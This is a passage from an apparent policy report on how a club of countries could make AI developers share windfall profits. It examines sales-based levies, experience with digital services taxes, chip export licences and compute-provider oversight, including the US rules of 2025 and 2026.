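Suppose the winner from the earlier example, which earns 2% of a $120 trillion world economy, has stayed outside the club but makes 40% of its sales in member markets.

| Slice of profit, as a share of gross world product | Profit in the slice | Rate | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.1% | $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
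| 0.1% to 1% | $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 2% | $1,200 billion | 20% | $240 billion |
| Total | $2,400 billion | | $250.8 billion |

The full duty is about $251 billion, and the club's 40% share of it is about $100 billion. If members instead took 40% of the profit first and then applied the rates, the rates would apply to a profit of only 0.8% of world product. None of that profit would reach the 20% band, and the levy would fall to $8.4 billion.

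A 40% share of sales is ambitious. The United States and China together produce over 40% of the world's output, so if sales are proportional to output, a club without either country would need members producing about 70% of the rest. The European Union alone might have 18% of sales and collect $45 billion.

Many American states already tax companies on a share of their profit based on where they make their sales. Governments have found it much harder to agree on this approach internationally. More than 140 countries negotiated over Pillar One, a plan to tax some of the profits of the largest multinationals where their customers live, but the talks failed to produce an agreement, according to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank. A club could at least begin with fewer countries.

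The company that bills customers in a member country would owe the levy, even if it had no office there, and the rest of its group would be liable if it did not pay. Several governments already tax the revenue of large internet companies that have no physical presence in the country, as EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* explains. If a developer with no property in any member country refused to pay, members could require its business customers to withhold part of each payment and send it to the tax office. If it refused to open its accounts, members could assume a high profit until it produced audited figures, much as the EU's carbon charge assumes high emissions.

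Splitting a single bill by sales also stops two members from charging for the same sale. A country with 5% of the developer's sales would collect about $12.5 billion, whatever other countries did. Signatories would be exempt, and an outsider would get credit for anything it had already paid into the common fund. For example, if it had paid $50 billion, $201 billion of the duty would remain, and the club's share would be $80 billion.

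Ordinary taxes are harder to handle. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggested that a well-designed global tax should replace payments under the Windfall Clause, but that a poorly designed national one should not. They doubted that the contract could draw this distinction in advance, and proposed an independent body to which companies could apply. A club would need a similar body if it credited anything other than payments into the common fund.

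### Sign, pay or leave

If the developer has the same profit margin everywhere, it earns $960 billion a year in the club. Its choices then look like this:

| What the developer does | Profit it keeps under an access condition | Profit it keeps under a levy |
|---|---|---|
| Signs | $2,149 billion | $2,149 billion |
| Sells in the club without signing | Not possible | $2,300 billion |
| Leaves the club's market | $1,440 billion | $1,440 billion |

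A developer that believes the ban will happen does best to sign. A developer facing the levy does best to pay it and never sign, because the levy is $100 billion and signing would cost $251 billion. It also has no reason to leave the member markets, since it would give up $960 billion to avoid the levy.

The levy is more credible but raises less than half as much, and it gives outsiders little reason to join. The club could increase the levy until signing became cheaper, but it would have to exceed 26% of the profit earned in the club, or two and a half times what a signatory owes on the same sales. A levy that high would be much harder to defend under trade law as equal treatment.

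Customers might also pay part of the levy. If the developer's worldwide revenue is $4.8 trillion, every extra $100 of sales in the club adds roughly $5 to the levy, which gives the developer some reason to charge more there. EconoFact treats who bears the existing taxes on internet companies as an open question, while the Tax Foundation likens them to excise taxes such as those on cigarettes. If a developer passed on the whole cost, the club's own businesses and households would be paying into the fund.

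### How a developer could shrink the bill

The developer could not lower the duty by moving profits to a subsidiary in a tax haven, because the formula uses worldwide profit and the location of customers. But if it split into two equal companies, each would earn 1% of world product and owe $10.8 billion. The total duty would fall from $251 billion to under $22 billion, and the club's share to less than $9 billion. To prevent this, members would have to treat companies with the same owners as one group, which gets difficult once the shares trade on a stock exchange and the two sets of owners begin to differ.

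A signatory might also sell its AI to a company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues thought this would usually fail, because the price counts as the signatory's profit and its directors should not accept less than the AI is worth to the company. The levy addresses such sales more directly, because whoever sells to customers in the club has to pay it.

The developer could instead sell through independent dealers outside the club, or have a German manufacturer buy its AI through an American subsidiary. If it disguised half of its club sales this way, the levy would fall to $50 billion. Members would need to base the levy on where people use the AI, which companies don't always know.

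The most difficult case is a developer that stops selling AI altogether. It might instead use its best model privately to design medicines. A levy on AI services would then raise nothing, but a levy on everything the group sells would still raise $100 billion if 40% of its medicines went to the club. Officials would not have to prove which medicines the AI had designed, as they would with import bans based on certification.

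But a developer could also use its AI to trade shares and currencies, and those profits wouldn't come from customers in any particular country. A model that anyone can download free may have no seller to charge. The levy works best on a company that earns its revenue from many paying customers, as the leading developers do now.

### Do foreign developers follow European AI rules?

The best evidence that a large market can influence foreign developers comes from the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies to any company offering a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. Its rules for these models took effect in August 2025. Regulators can enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, and the European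 Commission can order it to withdraw a model.

The Commission also published a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply. Kroet (2025), in Euronews, counted 26 companies among the first to sign. By September 2026, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025 and is still not on the list, nor are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

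The Commission says signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that refuses to sign can still sell in Europe if it shows in another way that it complies with the Act, so market access depends on compliance rather than on signing.

Meeting Europe's requirements also costs developers fairly little. Signatories promise to document their models, keep that documentation for ten years and adopt a copyright policy, according to the unofficial copy of the text in Zacherl (2025), *Code of Practice*. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and limit serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. None of the commitments involves sharing profits. The leading developers already did much of this work, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether they would hand over a tenth of their profit to keep their European customers.

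Some companies have delayed products in Europe, mostly because of privacy and competition law rather than the AI Act. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its American launch. Apple held back its AI features for iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, about five months after American users got them. In 2024 Meta excluded companies and residents in the EU from the licence for its new image-reading Llama models. Meta was giving those models away, so it lost no sales by excluding them.

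Pressure from a single country can work too. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in spring 2023, OpenAI blocked the service there, added privacy information and age checks, and restored access within about a month. Developers seem willing to hold a product back for a few months while they negotiate, but they rarely give up a large paying market over rules that are practical to follow.

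### What happened to taxes on digital services

Digital services taxes are a closer test, because governments used them to demand money from large foreign technology companies. Most take a few percent of the revenue these companies earn in the country from online advertising, marketplaces, social media or search. The French tax, for example, applies to groups with at least €750 million in revenue worldwide and €25 million in France.

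American companies pay most of the digital services taxes. According to CCIA's *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026), five European countries raised about $3.6 billion from these taxes in 2025, up from $1.6 billion in 2021. CCIA is an American industry group that campaigns against the taxes, but most of its figures come from official statistics or government estimates. The companies complained about the taxes but kept selling in these countries. The table combines the CCIA figures with rates from the Tax Foundation and adds two countries outside Europe that gave up their taxes.

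| Country | Rate | Raised in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2% | $1.25 billion | In force, but under negotiation |
| France | 3% | $875 million | In force; a budget bill that would have doubled the rate failed |
| Italy | 3% | $720 million | In force; extended to smaller companies in 2025 |
| Spain | 3% | $463 million | In force |
| Austria | 5%, on advertising only | $155 million | In force |
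| Türkiye | 5% | Not in the CCIA figures | Cut from 7.5% in 2026, with 2.5% to follow in 2027 |
| Canada | 3% | Nothing | Dropped in June 2025, just before the first payments |
| India | 2%, and 6% on advertising | Little or nothing | Dropped in two stages, in 2024 and 2025 |

Most of the resistance came from the US government. In 2021 it agreed to suspend its tariff threats against the five European countries in the CCIA figures, and they agreed to drop their taxes once Pillar One took effect. Pillar One never took effect, and the truce lapsed. Canada abandoned its tax two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

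On 26 June 2026, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax, and wrote that the tariff would override existing trade deals (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*). The EU had ratified its own trade deal with the United States the day before (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). The European Commission defended its members' right to levy the taxes and promised a quick response to any tariff (Interia Biznes, *UE zareagowała na groźby USA*). In July, Trump announced an investigation into EU trade practices over fines on American technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

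Trump may not be able to carry out the threat as he described it. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down his earlier "reciprocal" tariffs, and the general tariff that replaced them could last only 150 days (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). Other American trade laws allow tariffs against unfair foreign practices, but they usually require an investigation first.

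Britain has wavered more than the EU. Trump had already threatened it with a "big tariff" over its digital services tax in April (Lacey 2026, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*). In August, after American officials said the threat of a 100% tariff was not a bluff, the British government signalled that it might reconsider the tax (Ventura 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*).

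It had not settled the matter by late October, when *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) described the talks on the tax as stalled. That month, *Warehouse tax ‘dropped over fears of Trump trade war’* (Armstrong, 2026) reported a claim that the government had abandoned a different tax because it feared American retaliation.

Britain's hesitation is understandable, since the tax raises $1.25 billion a year, while the country sold about £60 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. Surprisingly, five European governments were still collecting their taxes in July 2026, after seven years of threats. A club could take some encouragement from that, but a $100 billion levy would be nearly 30 times what those five countries raised in 2025 and would probably draw a much stronger American response.

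Some campaigners already want to tax AI sales. In September 2026 a group of British organisations asked the government to keep the digital services tax and extend it to AI companies (Tax Justice UK, *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax*, 2026). In the example, the club's levy is about 5% of the developer's sales in member markets, the same rate as Austria's tax on online advertising. But an ordinary sales tax would apply from the first year and regardless of profit, even to developers that were losing money.

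### Who would give in first?

As before, the developer should in theory sign if the club provides more than about a tenth of the developer's profit, and the EU alone would provide enough.

The ban would also hurt the members, and their loss would depend on how good the next best product is. Customers in the club would spend $1.92 trillion a year on the developer's AI. If the best replacement were worth 10% less to them at the same price, they would lose $192 billion a year. If it were worth half as much, they would lose $960 billion, as much as the developer would. Many governments would probably give in first, because the developer would still have $1.44 trillion in profit from the rest of the world.

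The club is also least likely to have a good replacement when it needs one. If several companies sold AI of similar quality, they would compete on price, and none would easily earn 2% of the world's output. A developer that earns that much probably has a product its customers can't easily replace, so the threat of a ban is most believable before there is any windfall to share.

In late 2026, customers can still switch between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A club that banned one of them for refusing to sign would lose fairly little, but it would lose much more if all three refused together. This is a reason to use the access condition early and to ask for shares or other security at the same time. The levy could then cover developers that never signed, since members can collect it without losing access to the product.

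Members would still need a reason to stand up to Washington, and whether they have one depends on who keeps the money. If Britain accounted for 4% of the developer's sales, its part of the levy would be about $10 billion a year, eight times what its digital services tax raises now. If Britain kept that money, it might well decide that the levy was worth a trade dispute. But if the club's whole $100 billion went into a fund that paid everyone in the world equally, people in Britain would get back about $800 million, which is less than the digital services tax raises, and the government is already thinking of giving up that tax.

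## Could chip supply carry a duty to share?

If a club bans a developer's AI, the club's own hospitals and companies lose a tool they rely on. Withholding new chips from the developer would spare them that loss for a while, because the developer's existing chips would keep working. The United States already decides which foreign customers may buy the most advanced chips. In return for access, it has asked for security checks, a break with Chinese suppliers and a cut of the chip sales, but not a share of AI profits.

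### Where the supply chain can be closed

An AI chip passes through several companies on its way to a data centre. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuits, and a factory, usually in Taiwan, prints them on silicon with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. The factory or a partner then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data quickly. The shares in this table are rough industry estimates for 2025.

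| Stage | Main companies | Home state | How soon a refusal to supply would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, roughly 80% or more of AI chip sales | United States | Within months |
| Fabrication | TSMC, about 90% of the most advanced chips | Taiwan | Within months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, over half; Samsung and Micron, nearly all the rest | South Korea and the United States | Within months |
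| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML, all of them | Netherlands | Over several years |

Belfield noted that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list have between six and 59 manufacturers each. A designer that can't get memory can't finish its next batch of chips. A Dutch refusal to supply machines would take longer to have an effect, since a factory can keep using the ones it has. But ASML could also withhold spare parts and engineers.

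A chip club probably needs American agreement, as the climate models suggested a tariff club would. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could in theory form one without the United States and demand that American developers share. But they would be confronting the country that supplies much of their chipmaking equipment and, in Taiwan's case, most of its weapons. Even ASML makes the light source for its best machines in San Diego.

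### How American law reaches chips made abroad

Export laws normally cover goods that leave a country's territory. The American foreign direct product rule extends US licensing requirements to certain goods made abroad, if they were made with listed American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment was made with such technology.

Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and asks a Taiwanese factory to make it. The chip never enters the United States, but the factory uses American machines, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. If the chip is powerful enough, the factory therefore needs permission from the US Commerce Department to send it to China. A factory that ignored this rule could face heavy fines and lose access to the American equipment. The US used a version of the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei.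 In October 2022, the US added a version for advanced AI chips.

The Commerce Department could in principle refuse a licence to any buyer that had not accepted the sharing duty. Only the US government could impose that condition, though other members of the club could ask for it.

Export controls also do not apply to domestic sales. OpenAI needs no export licence to fill a data centre in Texas with chips, so a licence condition would miss American developers, which are among the most likely to earn a windfall. Congress would have to impose the duty on them through domestic law. The chip rules could then extend the same duty to foreign rivals, and American companies might lobby for that so that they are not the only ones paying.

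### What buyers have had to promise

In one early deal, the Emirati technology company G42, a large buyer, was willing to give up its Chinese business ties to get chips. The United Arab Emirates had needed licences for the best chips since 2023, because American officials feared that Chinese organisations would use them remotely or through shell companies. According to *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025), months of negotiation led G42 to sell its holdings in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and take Microsoft as a partner. In return, it could buy Nvidia's chips.

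Negotiating one deal at a time was slow. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published general terms in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which put countries into three tiers:

- *Close allies.* Eighteen countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips almost without limit.
- *Most of the world.* Each country could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice as many if it reached an agreement with the United States.
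- *Adversaries.* China and a few others remained effectively shut out.

A company based in a middle-tier country could obtain far more chips than its country's cap allowed by applying for approved status. To qualify, it had to make verifiable commitments on physical and computer security, and give assurances that it would not use the chips to violate human rights, for example through mass surveillance. Its chips would then no longer count towards the cap.

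The large American cloud companies could apply for blanket permission to build in most countries. With that permission, a company with a million chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed at most 250,000 outside the top tier and at most 70,000 in any one middle-tier country.

The aim was to keep computing power close to home, which is nearly the opposite of sharing it, but officials could use the same method to require sharing. If a licence can stop a company from placing more than 7% of its computing in one country, it could also require the company to reserve 1% for users in the poorest countries.

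On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework. The caps never took effect, so nobody knows how many governments would have signed agreements to double theirs. In August 2026, Nvidia told investors that the scope and timing of a replacement were still uncertain.

The offer of a doubled cap would probably have been too small to persuade a country to accept a sharing duty anyway. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and is worth $45,000 to its buyer. Losing the chance to buy 50,000 chips over three years would cost a country $750 million, or $250 million a year. If the duty were $250 billion a year and the fund paid nothing back, the joining condition set out earlier implies that a country would accept only if its chance of hosting the winner were below one in a thousand.

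### The Gulf agreements and Pax Silica

The Trump administration returned to individual deals, on a much larger scale. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, described two announced in May 2025. The UAE agreement included plans to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year and to build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would use about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. The Saudi agreement involved more than $80 billion of AI investment between U.S. and Saudi companies.

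The White House said the UAE had also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. This is the closest a foreign state has come to offering something other than good conduct in return for chip access. But investors expect a profit, and the new computing power would go to the United States, which already has the most.

The details took longer. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. Releasing chips in batches like this suits a club, because the club can withhold the next batch if a buyer breaks its promise.

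Under the same assumptions, an annual supply of 500,000 chips would be worth $7.5 billion a year to the UAE beyond what it paid for them. If the country had a 2% chance of hosting the winner, it would expect to owe $5 billion a year under the duty, so it would rather accept the duty than lose the chips. The threat of withholding chips is strongest against importers like the UAE, which want a great many chips but have a fairly small chance of winning.

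Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, does not make chip supply conditional on sharing AI. Its first signatories besides the United States were Singapore, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign at first, although they control two of the four stages in the table. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, said the group was not meant to penalise non-members. Officials choose members for what they can contribute and how well they fit American priorities, so many of the poorer countries that a sharing commitment is supposed to help would not qualify.

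### The 15% and 25% payments

In August 2025 the US government granted licences for Nvidia to sell the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, to some Chinese customers. Officials said they expected at least 15% of the revenue. Nvidia's smaller rival AMD faced the same demand. The government did not publish a regulation requiring the payment.

The 15% could have raised very little, because China's government restricted the purchases. Game Industry Library (2025), summarising Nvidia's November 2025 accounts, put H20 sales under the licences at about $50 million.

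The arrangement for the H200, a more powerful chip, had a firmer basis. From February 2026, the US government granted licences on condition that the chips passed through the United States for inspection on their way to China. Because the chips come from abroad, the government collects its share as a 25% import tariff when they enter the country.

In July an American official told Congress that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China then began to approve imports case by case, starting with the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but that the companies had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

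Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the following quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Express Tribune reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) that the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast.

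| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences from | August 2025 | February 2026 |
| Government's cut | 15% or more of revenue | 25% tariff |
| Legal form | Officials' stated expectation | Import tax |
| Reported sales | About $50 million by November 2025 | $2.4 billion in August to October 2026 |
| What the cut would come to | About $7.5 million at 15% | About $600 million |

The last figure is based on the assumptions that all the chips sold that quarter were H200s and that customs valued them at their sale price. Tariff revenue goes to the US Treasury, and no other country has a claim on it.

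Nvidia paid the tariff too, telling investors that it had been unable to pass any of it on to its customers. It could afford to because its chips are very profitable. Fortune (2025) put its gross margin, the part of each sale left after production costs, at 72.4% in mid-2025. At that margin, a $30,000 chip costs about $8,300 to make. Nvidia would still have about $14,200 after a $7,500 tariff, so it would rather pay than lose the sale.

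These payments are therefore a precedent for collecting money through chip licences, but not for requiring an outsider to share. A Chinese developer that bought H200s promised nothing about its future profits. The legality of the payments is also in dispute.

A club could put the same kind of charge on every AI chip and send the money to a common fund. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter ending in October 2026. At that pace, a 1% charge would raise about $4.3 billion a year, more than the $3.6 billion that five European countries collected from digital services taxes in 2025. The charge would start raising money straight away and would reach developers that had never signed a sharing commitment. But universities and struggling start-ups would contribute along with future winners. Most of the money would probably come from sales to American companies, so the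 US government would have to agree.

### Putting the duty in the sales contract

A chip condition could instead copy the contracts for flu viruses. Only buyers of more than, say, 50,000 advanced chips would have to sign an agreement with the fund before the purchase. They would promise a share of any windfall and agree not to pass the chips to a company that had not signed.

To enforce such a duty, somebody would have to know where the chips were. Belfield proposed giving each chip a unique identity and recording every transfer in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits would probably be enough to catch a large diversion, because a data centre that can train a leading model needs so many chips. If some went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible.

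Compute providers would need separate terms, because a developer that rents its computing may never buy a chip. Without those terms, a company could refuse the chip contract and rent the same processors from a provider that had signed it.

### Chips already delivered keep working

A supplier that stops deliveries affects only replacements and upgrades. Suppose a developer owns 400,000 chips that each last four years, buys 100,000 a year to replace the oldest, and each year's new chips are 40% faster than the previous year's. The table shows what happens if the club cuts the developer off while a rival of the same size keeps buying.

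| Years after the cut-off | Chips still in use | Computing power compared with the start | Computing power compared with the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 300,000 | 86% | 61% |
| 2 | 200,000 | 66% | 34% |
| 3 | 100,000 | 39% | 14% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

After a year, the developer has lost a quarter of its chips but only 14% of its computing power, because the chips it retires are its slowest. It falls behind its rival much faster than its own computing power shrinks, so the threat matters most to a developer that is still competing with others.

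A developer that had already won might care less about its rival and more about its income. Suppose the winner in the earlier example refuses to pay its $250 billion duty, and its annual profit of $2.4 trillion is proportional to its computing power. In the first year, its computing power averages about 7% below the starting level, which costs it $170 billion, so it saves money by refusing. In the second year, the average shortfall is about 24%, and the loss of $575 billion is more than twice the duty.

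By this estimate, the members would have to hold out for more than a year. During that time, their own hospitals would get less service, because a developer with less computing power can answer fewer requests. Chipmakers would lose one of their largest customers.

The winner could also make the wait much longer. If it kept its old chips running past their fourth year, it would pay more for electricity and repairs, but in this example its computing power would stay at its original level. Four years after the cut-off, that would be 26% of its rival's. It could also buy an extra year's supply before refusing to pay. Belfield's point that stockpiled chips soon go out of date applies mainly to a company trying to stay at the frontier, and a winner collecting $2.4 trillion a year might be content with older chips.

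Other ways around the cut-off include smuggling chips and renting them, although a November 2026 US rule makes renting harder for Chinese companies.

### Location checks and renewable licences

Hardware features could give suppliers some control after delivery. The simplest would check where a chip is. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip is 2,000 kilometres further away than its owner claims, the round trip will take at least 20 milliseconds longer. The owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive faster than light allows. The check can therefore detect a chip that has been moved too far away, but not unauthorised use of a chip that is still in the right building.

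A renewable licence would do more, because the chip would need a new digital certificate every few months and would slow down or stop without one. Belfield also described a version in which several parties must approve a large training run before the chips will start it.

If the chips in the four-year example needed a licence renewed every three months, a developer that refused to pay could lose the use of all 400,000 within three months, including old and stockpiled ones. A sharing fund could make each renewal depend on payment, which it could check without inspecting what the chips were computing.

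But whoever issued the certificates could shut down a country's AI at short notice. Few governments would give the United States that power over their hospitals and banks, and the United States would be unlikely to give it to an international fund. Requiring several states to agree before refusing a renewal would make abuse less likely, but it would also let one friendly government protect a developer that had not paid. Anyone who stole the signing keys could keep excluded chips running or threaten to stop everyone else's.

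The technology is also unfinished. In 2024 Belfield put these hardware features after registries and audits, because engineers still had to build them into new generations of chips without making the chips slow, costly or insecure. Location checks have since advanced the most. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that lets data-centre operators confirm where their chips are. In August 2026 it still described compulsory tracking and throttling (slowing a chip remotely) as conditions the US government might impose. Any such requirement would cover new chips and leave most of those already in use unchanged.

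Just the suggestion of remote control can put buyers off. After American lawmakers proposed compulsory features, China's government publicly asked whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, and Nvidia said this had discouraged customers. The company denied that its chips contained any.

### Would strict terms drive buyers away?

Chipmakers bear some of the cost when a government changes the terms. In April 2025, the United States told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell H20 chips to China. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for unwanted stock and purchase commitments and could not ship another $2.5 billion of chips that quarter. It took a further $0.4 billion charge for the H200 in the first half of its 2027 financial year. These are large sums, but Nvidia's quarterly revenue has since grown from $44.1 billion to $115.8 billion, and licensed sales to China made up only about 2%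 of the latest figure.

Nvidia worries more about losing the market for good. Jensen Huang, its chief executive when the controls on China began, has long argued that they encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American firms out, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia told investors that its absence from China's data centres had helped competitors attract more customers and software developers, and that the rules had led some customers outside China to "design-out" American chips. The company has an interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable, because engineers who have rewritten their software for another company's chips may not switch back when the rules relax.

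The Biden administration's answer, according to Winter-Levy, was that buyers had no other supplier. In January 2025 officials saw no evidence that China could export AI chips in large numbers while it was short of them at home. Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre abroad with its own advanced chips. Winter-Levy accepted that the US advantage could shrink as Chinese production grew. Egan was more concerned about allies, some of which were already asking for computing that did not depend on the United States. Egan also noted that China was putting close to $100 billion into its chip industry through one state fund.

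Recent prices suggest that most buyers outside China still have little choice of supplier. TNW (2026) reported that Nvidia had told customers to expect server prices to rise by more than 15% from early 2027. It also described European plans for AI sites that would each use at least 100,000 advanced chips bought on the open market. If these buyers accept a 15% price rise from Nvidia, a charge of 1% or 2% for a sharing fund is unlikely to make them switch suppliers.

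A windfall duty should be easier still for most of them to accept, because they would pay nothing unless they earned a windfall. A European research centre with almost no chance of earning $2.4 trillion a year could sign with little thought, whereas security inspections would cost it money every year. The buyers most likely to reject the contract are those that expect to earn a windfall, or whose governments refuse to depend on foreign suppliers. China's government held back purchases of H20s and H200s even though the licences required no share of its companies' AI profits.

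## Could rented computing carry a duty to share?

A buyer can keep using a chip after its maker stops deliveries, but a customer who rents one loses access as soon as the compute provider closes the account. The provider also deals with the customer for years, knows whom to bill and measures how much computing the customer uses. A club could therefore check throughout the contract whether the customer is meeting a condition.

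### What a provider can see and do

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued that governments could enforce AI rules through compute providers, much as they use banks to catch money laundering. They gave providers four jobs:

- *Security.* Providers protect models and data from theft.
- *Record keeping.* They keep basic records of who uses how much computing.
- *Verification.* They check who their customers are and some of what those customers do.
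- *Enforcement.* They limit or refuse service to customers that break the rules.

Heim and colleagues thought that billing records and basic technical data would probably let a provider work out how much computing a job used and whether it was training a new model or running a finished one. Finding out finer details, such as what data was used for training, would require access to the customer's code.

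A cloud provider's records don't show a developer's profit, so a sharing fund would still need audited accounts. But the records would help the auditors. If a developer reported very few sales while running a finished model on 100,000 chips day and night, the auditors would know to check its sales figures.

Many countries would need to adopt the scheme, since developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. Heim and colleagues suggested that a country's access to AI chips might depend on joining. They also warned that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, including to foreign governments.

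In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those training very capable models. The department had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump had signed in January 2021, but the proposal still stalled.

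Similar checks returned as conditions of chip licences. Under the January 2026 terms for selling H200s to China, exporters must describe the buyer's procedures for checking its own customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Exporters must also list any planned remote users in countries such as China, Cuba and Belarus. The conditions the government places on the chip's seller thus affect the people who will rent the chip, and it could impose a sharing duty on them in the same way.

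### The American rule of November 2026

For years, American export controls did not cover rented computing. The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, took the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing over a network was not an export (see the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*). Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world (see Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*), but the same company could rent those chips from somebody else. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, filled data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing to Chinese technology firms, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*.

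An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

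"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip power used in the export rules. The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips, in the Federal Register (2026), covers chips that score below 21,000, so a Chinese tenant would need more than about 570 of them to exceed that threshold. At the earlier price of $30,000 a chip, that is about $17 million of hardware, which is very little for a company training a leading model.

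The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the tenant is, because the government thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter files reports, which Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, said were monthly. These examples show how the two requirements fit together:

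| Data centre | Largest tenant | Does the chip supplier need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese-owned, in Portugal | Chinese company renting 400 H200s | No |
| Portuguese-owned, in Portugal | Chinese company renting 1,000 H200s | Yes |
| Portuguese-owned, in Portugal | French company renting 1,000 H200s | No, unless its ultimate parent is in a listed country |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | Yes |
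| American-owned, in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | No, if the exporter reports |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | Chinese company renting 1,000 H200s | Yes |

If the Chinese company in the first row later asked for 1,000 chips, the Portuguese owner would need a licence to agree, even though it had bought the chips legally. The rule counts a change of use as a new transaction. It also adds together data centres that share work over a network. Data centres that already served such tenants have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop. Recommendation systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

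Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that providers and exporters have to look into who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. The government also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. This is fairly close to the clause in Trager and colleagues' certification plan that punishes members for not enforcing the bans.

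Businesses reacted long before the February deadline. Nvidia warned its customers about the risks of serving Chinese clients, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relayed reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Data-centre owners with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, according to *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

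A rule about tenants can work quickly, partly because suppliers and lenders avoid anything that might break it. This caution could be a problem for a sharing club, which would want providers to keep serving developers that had signed.

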